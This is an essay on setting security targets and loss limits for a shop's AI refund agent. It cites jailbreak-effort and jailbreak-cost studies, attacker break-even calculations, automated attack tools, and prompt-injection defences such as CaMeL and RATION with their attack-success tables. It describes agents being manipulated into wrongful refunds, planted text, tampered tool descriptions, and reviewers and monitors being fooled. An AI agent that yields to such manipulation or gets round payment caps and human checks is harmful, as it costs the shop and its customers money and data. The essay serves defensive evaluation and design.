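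The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have rated these two the same. Measuring expert time distinguishes them, because the second took about 40 times as long to break.

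The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests that a category is easier to defend when it has few legitimate uses, because the safeguards can be strict without obstructing honest users. A refund agent would then be harder to defend, since most refund requests are legitimate. The shop therefore can't take a figure of seven hours from a model's defences against biological misuse and apply it to its refund agent.

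Buying a more capable model may not help either. AISI found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The effort developers put into their defences seemed to matter far more.

More recently, The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

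Other testers measure attacker effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24.

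The $14,000 figure applies to a sample of common attacks, so someone with a better idea might succeed for less. FAR.AI warns that withstanding the sampled attacks doesn't guarantee security.

### A target for the refund agent

A target for the refund agent could be that it gives no undeserved refund within 500 adaptive attempts and 40 expert hours. These limits are nearly equal for a person who spends five minutes on each attempt, since 500 attempts would take nearly 42 hours, but they differ for other attackers. A program could make 500 attempts within minutes, while a patient expert might spend 40 hours on 50 long conversations. The test should therefore continue until the testers have reached both limits.

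Before the test, the shop also has to write down what the testers know, which tools and accounts they have, what counts as an attempt and which version of the agent they attack. It should let them practise on a copy of the agent, and count those hours too. If a tester gets a refund after 12 hours, the agent has failed, even if the developers repair the fault the same day. The repaired agent needs a new test, with testers who know about the repair.

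Attempts within a campaign aren't independent, because the testers chose each one based on the last. The rule of three therefore applies to whole campaigns, each run by one tester or team. If N campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is the exact form of the rule.

| Campaigns of 40 hours, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the next one's chance of success |
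|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single clean campaign is thus very weak evidence. Even if 19 out of 20 such campaigns would succeed, the shop's one campaign could be the one that fails. To claim with 95% confidence that R(40 hours) is at least 90%, the shop needs 29 campaigns, all clean, which take 1,160 hours. At 60 euros an hour, that comes to about 70,000 euros, which is a lot for one shop but may be reasonable for a company that sells the same agent to hundreds of shops. The campaigns must also be independent, because five teams that use the same attack software may provide little more evidence than one team.

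The shop could instead invite 1,160 people for an hour each. The result would be just as good if only total effort mattered, as in the simplest model that Littlewood and colleagues consider, but they doubt that real attacks work like this. If it takes ten hours to learn how the agent responds to pressure, a thousand one-hour sessions provide almost no evidence about what an attacker could do in the eleventh hour.

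When some campaigns succeed, testers can calculate the effort per success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per target by the share of targets on which the attack succeeds. If 20 testers spend eight hours each on average and four of them get a refund, the effort is 8 / 0.2 = 40 hours per success. Dividing this by the effort per success without any defences gives the factor by which the defences increase it.

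But the average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the four successful testers each needed ten minutes, and the other 16 each gave up after ten hours. The average time per success is still about 40 hours, even though one tester in five broke the agent in ten minutes. A target should therefore state what share of attackers must still be unsuccessful after 40 hours of trying, rather than the average time per success.

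### The attacker's break-even

The figure of 40 hours still needs a justification. One approach is to ask how much effort would make an attack on the agent unprofitable. A search pays if

cost of finding the wording < g + u × (r × g − c),

where g is the gain per successful refund, u the number of further uses before the shop fixes the fault, r the chance that each use works and c its cost. The first g is the refund that ends the search.

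For the refund agent, g is 200 euros. If each five-minute try has a 1% chance of success, a customer who learns from the replies needs 100 tries on average, or about 8 hours 20 minutes. That search costs 125 euros for someone who values an hour at 15 euros, so the first refund covers it. At 30 euros an hour, it costs 250 euros, and the customer needs a second refund to cover it. With a wording that works 30% of the time, the second refund takes another 17 minutes on average.

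The next table shows how long a search could take before it stopped paying.

| Uses of the wording after the first success | Attacker's hour worth 15 euros | Attacker's hour worth 60 euros |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the shop closes the account | 13 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 | 52 hours | 12 hours |
| 2,000, by many people | about 7,800 hours | about 1,800 hours |

A 40-hour target is more than enough if a wording works only once. If the wording can be used ten more times, the target still deters an expert who could earn 60 euros an hour elsewhere, but a customer whose time is worth 15 euros an hour would profit even after spending 40 hours. A customer without an expert's skill would probably need longer, since AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak.

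The last row assumes that the person who finds the wording collects the gains from all 2,000 uses, perhaps by selling it. No realistic target makes that search unprofitable. Repairing the fault sooner can achieve more than raising the target. At 2,000 uses a month, a shop that fixes the fault within a day allows about 67 uses, and the break-even for the 15-euro attacker falls from 7,800 hours to about 275.

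AInauten describes ACE, a benchmark that measures the average cost of breaking an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cost $10.21 to break. The next most resistant of the six models cost $1.15, and the other four cost less than a dollar each. These figures come from a single set-up, so they don't show what breaking the refund agent would cost. If the cost were similar, a single refund would repay the attack many times over.

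Testers can also search directly for profitable attacks. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), an automated opponent played four economic games against AI agents and looked for any strategy that increased its profit. It had no library of attacks and learned only from the outcomes, yet it systematically exploited agents that were otherwise strong. When the researchers used the games that exposed weaknesses to write rules for the agent's prompt, many of the earlier exploits failed. The shop could run a similar opponent against a copy of the refund agent and score the opponent by the refunds it won minus the cost of its attempts.

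### Exploits that are hard to find and easy to copy

Littlewood and colleagues restricted their measure of effort to the first breach through each vulnerability, because they noted that some vulnerabilities allow many further breaches with little effort, so breaches come in clusters.

Suppose testers find two ways of getting a wrongful refund, each of which works 30% of the time. The first takes 60 hours to discover, but then anyone can paste the wording into the chat. The second takes 20 hours to discover and needs five hours of skilled conversation every time. Only the second fails the 40-hour target, but the shop should worry more about the first, because once discovered it earns an attacker 720 euros an hour, compared with 12 for the second.

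Smart-card evaluators deal with this by scoring an attack twice, once for working it out and once for repeating it on another card. The shop could likewise record the effort to reuse an exploit beside the effort to find it. AI developers are moving in this direction. Anthropic has published a draft framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, because no agreed one existed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

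Attackers can share failed attempts as well as successful ones. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who tries passwords from a finite list. Each wrong password shortens the list, and the attacker can sell the remaining list to someone else, who then needs less effort. Forty people on a forum who spend an hour each and post their failed attempts may together nearly match one 40-hour campaign, though none of them would look persistent in the shop's log.

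### Practice that the shop cannot see

An attacker may do most of the work on a system other than the target. Littlewood and colleagues count learning on an entirely different system as effort, and this kind of learning is easy with AI models because the attacker can rent the model behind the agent or download an open one. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that jailbreaks a researcher had found on small open models transferred directly to leading systems.

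The shop's log then shows a customer who succeeded on the second attempt, and anyone who estimated the effort from the log would conclude that the agent was very easy to break, even though the customer may have practised for 50 hours. It is more dangerous to assume that an attacker must make every attempt on the shop's agent. If the shop relies on the figure of 500 attempts and blocks customers after five, it does little to stop someone who made the other 495 on a model at home. A limit on attempts protects the agent only to the extent that attackers have to practise on the agent itself, so the target needs to include hours as well as attempts.

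### Attackers that cost almost nothing to run

Hours are a good measure of effort as long as people do the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers using a program to send one system thousands of prompts until it gave a dangerous answer it had first refused. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert may spend a long time building such a tool, but each further attack takes little human time.

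This changes the break-even point. Suppose an automated attempt on the refund agent costs 5 cents. At a 1% chance of success, a refund costs the attacker 5 euros on average. Blind sampling at the agent's ordinary failure rate of 1 in 10,000 costs 500 euros per refund, so it loses money. At 1 cent per attempt, the same refund costs 100 euros, and even an attacker who learns nothing makes a profit. The same failure rate then no longer deters anyone who can make that many attempts.

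A target for automated attacks should include a budget in money or computing as well as hours, and the shop should review it whenever better or cheaper attack tools appear. An agent that withstood 40 hours of attacks by experts in spring may fail within an hour when the same experts use the tools available in autumn.

### Attackers who don't want money

The break-even calculation also assumes that attackers care about profit. Littlewood and colleagues list personal satisfaction, revenge and curiosity among the rewards for an attack, and the journalist who spent hours emptying a snack machine had no financial reason to do it. Such attackers may even prefer a difficult target. Fear of detection can count as a negative reward, but it hardly deters someone who intends to publish the result.

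Even for thieves, the attacker's gain can differ greatly from the owner's loss. A refund costs the shop about what the customer gains, but a stolen customer list might sell for 500 euros and cost the shop and its customers a hundred times as much. If the attacker's time is worth 60 euros an hour, a little over eight hours of work would make the theft unprofitable, but a shop that set its target there would be relying on the list's low resale price to prevent a much larger loss. For harm of that size, it makes more sense to choose the strongest attacker the agent must withstand, as nuclear regulators do, than to base the target on what the attack would earn.

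## Limiting the loss from a failure that someone has found

An agent that meets a 40-hour effort target still won't stop everyone, and one clean test campaign is weak evidence that the agent meets it. The shop can instead assume that somebody will find a wording that gets wrongful refunds, work out what that would cost, and release the agent only if it can afford the loss. The shop then doesn't need to estimate how likely the discovery is. This approach resembles Brown and Cox's advice to choose the defence that minimises the largest expected loss.

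### The loss bound

Once a wording works, the shop pays wrongful refunds until it notices, and goes on paying them until its response takes effect. So

loss from one exploit = loss per success × (successes before detection + successes before the fix takes effect).

Suppose the shop notices after 20 wrongful refunds and needs two hours to act. During that time, customers use the wording 10 times an hour, and it works 30% of the time. This adds 2 × 10 × 0.3 = 6 refunds, so at 200 euros each, the total loss is 200 × (20 + 6) = 5,200 euros. If nobody noticed, the shop would lose 14,400 euros a day.

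The shop can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Acting within one hour instead of two saves three refunds, or 600 euros, while noticing after 10 refunds instead of 20 saves 2,000 euros. If customers used the wording 100 times an hour, acting an hour sooner would save more than noticing ten refunds sooner.

But 5,200 euros is the average loss. If all 20 tries in those two hours work, the loss is 8,000 euros. The number of wrongful refunds before staff notice one also varies. If they have a 5% chance of noticing each, they notice the first after an average of 20, but about one time in twenty it takes more than 58.

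### Where the bound fails

An attacker can choose which order to claim for. A typical wrongful refund costs 200 euros, but if the agent can also refund a 3,000-euro sofa, 26 refunds could cost 78,000 euros. The shop should therefore base its estimate on the largest loss that one success can cause. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has a similar measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

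Nor does a quick reaction help where a single success does lasting harm, as with the customer list.

The bound also depends on how many people try the exploit at once. If a popular video raises the rate from 10 tries an hour to 1,000, the two hours add 600 refunds instead of six, and the loss rises to 124,000 euros. The formula covers only one exploit, so the loss from each new exploit has to be counted separately.

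### Caps per account and in total

The shop could limit each account to one automatic refund a month. This would cut the loss caused by the 200 people who share a wording to about 40,000 euros, as would closing an account after its first wrongful refund. But the loss would still grow with the number of accounts.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated the same problem with 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. Their company could tolerate a total exposure of $250,000 a day. A price alert made all the agents more likely to buy at the same time. Every order passed its own check, but the total reached 2.4 times the company's limit on average, and 48 times with 1,000 agents. When the agents shared one account that reserved money for each order's likely loss before payment, the total stayed within the limit in every run with correctly estimated losses.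 These agents weren't under attack, but losses from dishonest customers who each stay under a personal cap add up in the same way.

Stopping the agents only after losses had reached the limit worked less well. Total losses reached 1.03 times the limit when the system detected losses instantly, and 2.2 times when it detected them late. The system therefore has to enforce a cap before money is paid out.

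A total cap is harder to set for the refund agent, because most refunds are legitimate. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day, 950 of them for returned goods that the warehouse has already scanned. The other 50, such as refunds for parcels that customers report lost, depend on the agent's judgement. A cap on all refunds would have to be above 1,000 a day, which would allow a lot of fraud.

The shop can set a much tighter cap on judgement refunds. Its payment system could reject any above 250 euros and pause after every 20 until an employee has checked them. A wording that works could then cost the shop at most 20 × 250 = 5,000 euros between checks. Unlike the 5,200 euros above, this limit holds even if the wording works every time and a thousand accounts use it.

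The cap can also delay honest customers, because attackers can use up all 20 places and leave everyone else to wait for the next check. In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared limit let through all routine orders before a rush but only 14% of the orders during it, and routine orders afterwards had to wait for the limit to reset. The shop would see a similar rush of honest returns after Christmas. It could schedule more checks in January, which is safer than raising the cap and forgetting to lower it again.

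### Narrow permissions

Removing a permission can prevent a loss altogether. The refund agent doesn't need to choose a bank account, since the payment system can always send the money to the card that paid for the order. If the agent can't enter another account, planted text can't make it redirect a refund. The agent also needs to look up only the current customer's orders. Without permission to export the customer list, it can't do so however a request is worded.

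OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. If a maximum refund is set only in the agent's instructions, a customer may persuade the agent to exceed it. A payment system that enforces the maximum will refuse the refund even then. The code that enforces it has to be correct, though, since Meta blamed the Instagram thefts on a bug outside the AI tool.

### Confirmation by people who get tired

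Some actions that could cause serious losses have to remain possible, and the usual safeguard is to have a person confirm them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this safeguard with 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. The researchers replaced one ordinary approval request in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

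An automated check that Anthropic was promoting blocked 89% of the same commands. The commands were plainly dangerous, and no attacker had refined them to get past the check, so the rate may be lower for manipulative customers.

Giving people more control over the rules may not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. The group blocked fewer excessive actions than people who had to decide on every action individually. A cap in the payment system avoids this problem because nobody has to decide again each time.

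Reviewers also need enough information to judge an action, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain it. An employee who sees only "180 euros, lost parcel" can't tell that the customer spent an hour pressuring the agent for the refund. So the approval request should show the conversation and the account's earlier refunds.

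Even a poor reviewer can limit repeated losses. Suppose an employee catches 13.6% of wrongful refunds, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. The chance of missing any given one is 86%, which is far too high to protect the customer list, since a single failure can leak it. But the chance of missing 20 wrongful refunds in a row is 0.864^20, or about 5%. If the employee is tired and catches only 5% of them, that chance rises to 36%. Both figures assume that the employee is equally likely to catch each refund regardless of the others, and they are too low if the same story fools the employee every time.

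The shop should therefore rarely ask for confirmation. An employee who receives 50 judgement refunds a day has time to read each conversation, but one who receives 1,000 would probably approve nearly all of them, as Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission requests.

### Separating untrusted content from the power to act

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick test for dangerous combinations of abilities. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

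- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, which can be human approval or another reliable check. The refund agent has all three, because it reads what strangers write, sees order records and pays out money. The shop has to accept text from strangers, but it can stop the agent from paying unsupervised. The warehouse scan is a reliable check for 950 of the 1,000 daily refunds, and the other 50 need the cap and an employee. Meta cautions that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or users who confirm warnings blindly.

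CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates reading from acting within a single task. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads untrusted content, such as emails, and extracts values from it. It can't use tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value to keep track of it.
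4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules, and blocks the call if a value may not be used in that way.

An instruction planted in an email can therefore change a value, such as a name or an amount, but it can't add a step to the plan. The rules can stop a changed value from reaching a sensitive tool.

The design assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it doesn't stop a customer who manipulates the agent in the chat. The shop could adapt it by writing the refund plan itself and treating everything the customer types as untrusted. The customer could then affect only the order number and the reason for the return. This would be much safer, but the agent would do little more than an online form with those two fields.

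### Limiting what builds up during a run

A strict plan works badly when an agent has to adapt to what it finds. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a system from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, lets the agent adapt but limits how much it can do in one run. Before the run, a model reads the user's request and picks out explicit limits, such as a named recipient or a maximum total. It also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. Past runs in that category determine which tools the agent may use and how many tool calls, changes and units of text are normal. By default, the threshold for each of these counts is the 95th percentile of those runs.

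During the run, a fixed program checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the list. If the agent exceeds a threshold for normal activity, the program holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by 50% so that it doesn't keep interrupting.

Du and colleagues tested the system against planted text in the customer-service part of DTap, a benchmark that covers 14 areas of work. The attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 92.5% of its tasks with the system and 94.4% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Some attacks still succeeded, so a shop would need caps as well.

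Most of the protection came from simple rules. On DTap's telecom tasks, the explicit limits cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the list of usual tools cut it further to 6.4%. The thresholds for unusual activity made no further difference on those tasks, but on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, they cut the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%.

With up to 200 runs per telecom task, adaptive attackers raised the success rate to as much as 15.7%. All their successes relied on altered tool descriptions, which the design assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers protected the descriptions and let the attackers adapt again, the rate was 1.2%.

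RATION also treats the user's request as trusted input. If a manipulative customer asked for 600 euros, the system might record 600 euros as the authorised amount, so the shop would have to set the limits itself. RATION's counts cover only a single run. A customer who opens ten conversations starts ten counts, so the shop needs caps per account and in total.

### What such designs cost in completed tasks

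The table compares RATION with four other designs. Tool Filter chooses a fixed set of tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. Progent applies written rules to tools and the values passed to them, and DRIFT adjusts such rules during the run. The table counts tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | DTap: attacks succeed | DTap: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
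|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 31.1% | 77.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 29.2% | 67.5% | 5.4% | 36.7% |

The figures come from RATION's own developers, who used an approximate version of CaMeL on DTap. The AgentDyn tests ran on GPT-4.1, a much older model. Still, a near-zero attack success rate means little if the agent completes no tasks.

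CaMeL's results vary widely between tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as before. On the same benchmark, Du and colleagues found that it let through 0.2% of attacks but cut completed tasks from 86.0% to 42.5%. How CaMeL was set up may explain part of the difference. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL needs a description of what each tool returns, because it writes its program before it sees any results. Developers have to add these descriptions only once.

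A refund follows much the same steps every time, so a strict design should limit a refund agent less than an agent with open-ended tasks. The shop can measure the effect by replaying conversations with honest customers and counting how many the agent completes without an employee. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than a given number of human interventions.

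### Noticing quiet misuse

An alarm that counts refunds per hour will miss someone who takes one a day. Reading the conversations works better, because the chance of noticing then depends on how many wrongful refunds there are, not on how quickly they come. If the employee catches 13.6% of them, this person gets about seven before the first catch, which costs the shop roughly 1,500 euros.

Once staff catch one of these refunds, they can use a good log to search for similar conversations and find the refunds they missed. OpenAI recommends recording who started each task, what the agent did, who approved it and what changed as a result.

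Some misuse, such as a believable but false story about a lost parcel, leaves no sign for anyone to notice. The check after every 20 refunds doesn't help if the employee believes the story too. Only a longer-term cap limits this loss, and only loosely. The agent pays about 1,500 judgement refunds a month, so a monthly cap of 1,800 would leave room for 300 undetected fraudulent refunds, worth up to 75,000 euros. To reduce this loss, the shop would have to ask for evidence, such as a statement from the courier, which would also burden honest customers.

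### Withdrawing the agent before repairing it

A quick repair may stop the wording that staff have seen but not its variants. A test of Anthropic's automated check offers some evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check. When Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

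Suppose the shop's fix halves the success rate of the wording and its variants from 30% to 15%. At 10 tries an hour, customers still get 1.5 refunds an hour, or 7,200 euros a day. That is more than the total loss in the original calculation, which assumed that the fix ended the problem.

The shop should therefore first withdraw the agent's power to pay judgement refunds, and restore it only after testers have failed to find a variant of the attack that works. Withdrawal blocks every wording of the attack at once. It adds little work if the shop withdraws only this power, since handling 50 refunds a day by hand takes about four hours of staff time and the agent continues to pay refunds that the warehouse has confirmed.

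OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. An access token that the agent has already passed on may still work after the agent stops, and revoking a token may not halt work in progress. The shop also has to hold refunds that are waiting in the payment queue. It should rehearse and time these steps before launch, because until then the two hours in the loss calculation are only a guess.

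### A release criterion for the refund agent

The shop could release the agent if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. **Ordinary use.** The agent produces no wrongful refund in 30,000 independent runs that represent honest conversations, which supports the limit of 1 in 10,000.
2. **Attack.** Skilled testers who know how the agent works get no undeserved refund within 500 adaptive attempts and 40 expert hours. They attack the complete agent, with its real tools and settings.
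3. **Loss if an attack succeeds.** The shop assumes that a wording which always works is public. In a rehearsal, the agent pays out no more than 5,000 euros before an employee has to check the refunds. No single action can cost more than 250 euros or reveal another customer's data.
4. **Reopening.** The risk owner reconsiders the approval every three months, and also if the agent gets a new model, tool, permission or source of content. If a working wording appears, or an employee finds a wrongful refund that someone could repeat, the agent loses its power to pay judgement refunds the same day.

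The figures suit this shop, and another shop would choose its own. This shop could also add a statistical monitor like Singh's, which would stop the agent automatically when failures accumulate.

### Why a good score on one part can't offset another

A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in one category, which is a reason not to let it make up for a weak loss limit in a single score. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and the text of an email. If a kind of field makes up a share s of all fields, and the overall rate of violations is at most α, the rate for that kind can still be as high as α/s. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% would allow a rate of about 8% among them. In one test with an overall limit of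 10%, the measured overall rate was 2.9%, but the control had let through every attacked field of this kind.

The shop's figures support the same conclusion. Reducing the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents nine wrongful refunds a month, which saves 1,800 euros. Without a loss limit, the shared wording in the earlier example cost the shop 120,000 euros.

A strict loss limit also doesn't make up for weak resistance to attack, because it applies to each breach separately. Suppose customers spend 25 hours a month trying to manipulate the agent. If a breach takes 40 hours on average and costs 5,000 euros, the expected loss is about 3,100 euros a month. If the average falls to one hour, the expected loss rises to 125,000 euros a month.

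A high failure rate in ordinary use also weakens the loss limit. At 1 failure in 10,000, honest customers receive about one wrongful refund every three days, so 20 in one day stand out. At 1 in 100, they receive about 33 a day, and staff could easily mistake 20 more for a bad day.

An agent that fails one part of its testing can still go live with fewer permissions. If testers get a refund they aren't owed after 12 hours of trying, the shop can let the agent answer questions and pay refunds that the warehouse has confirmed, while employees decide the other 50 refund requests a day. This gives the developers time to fix the fault, and the agent still saves the shop most of the work.
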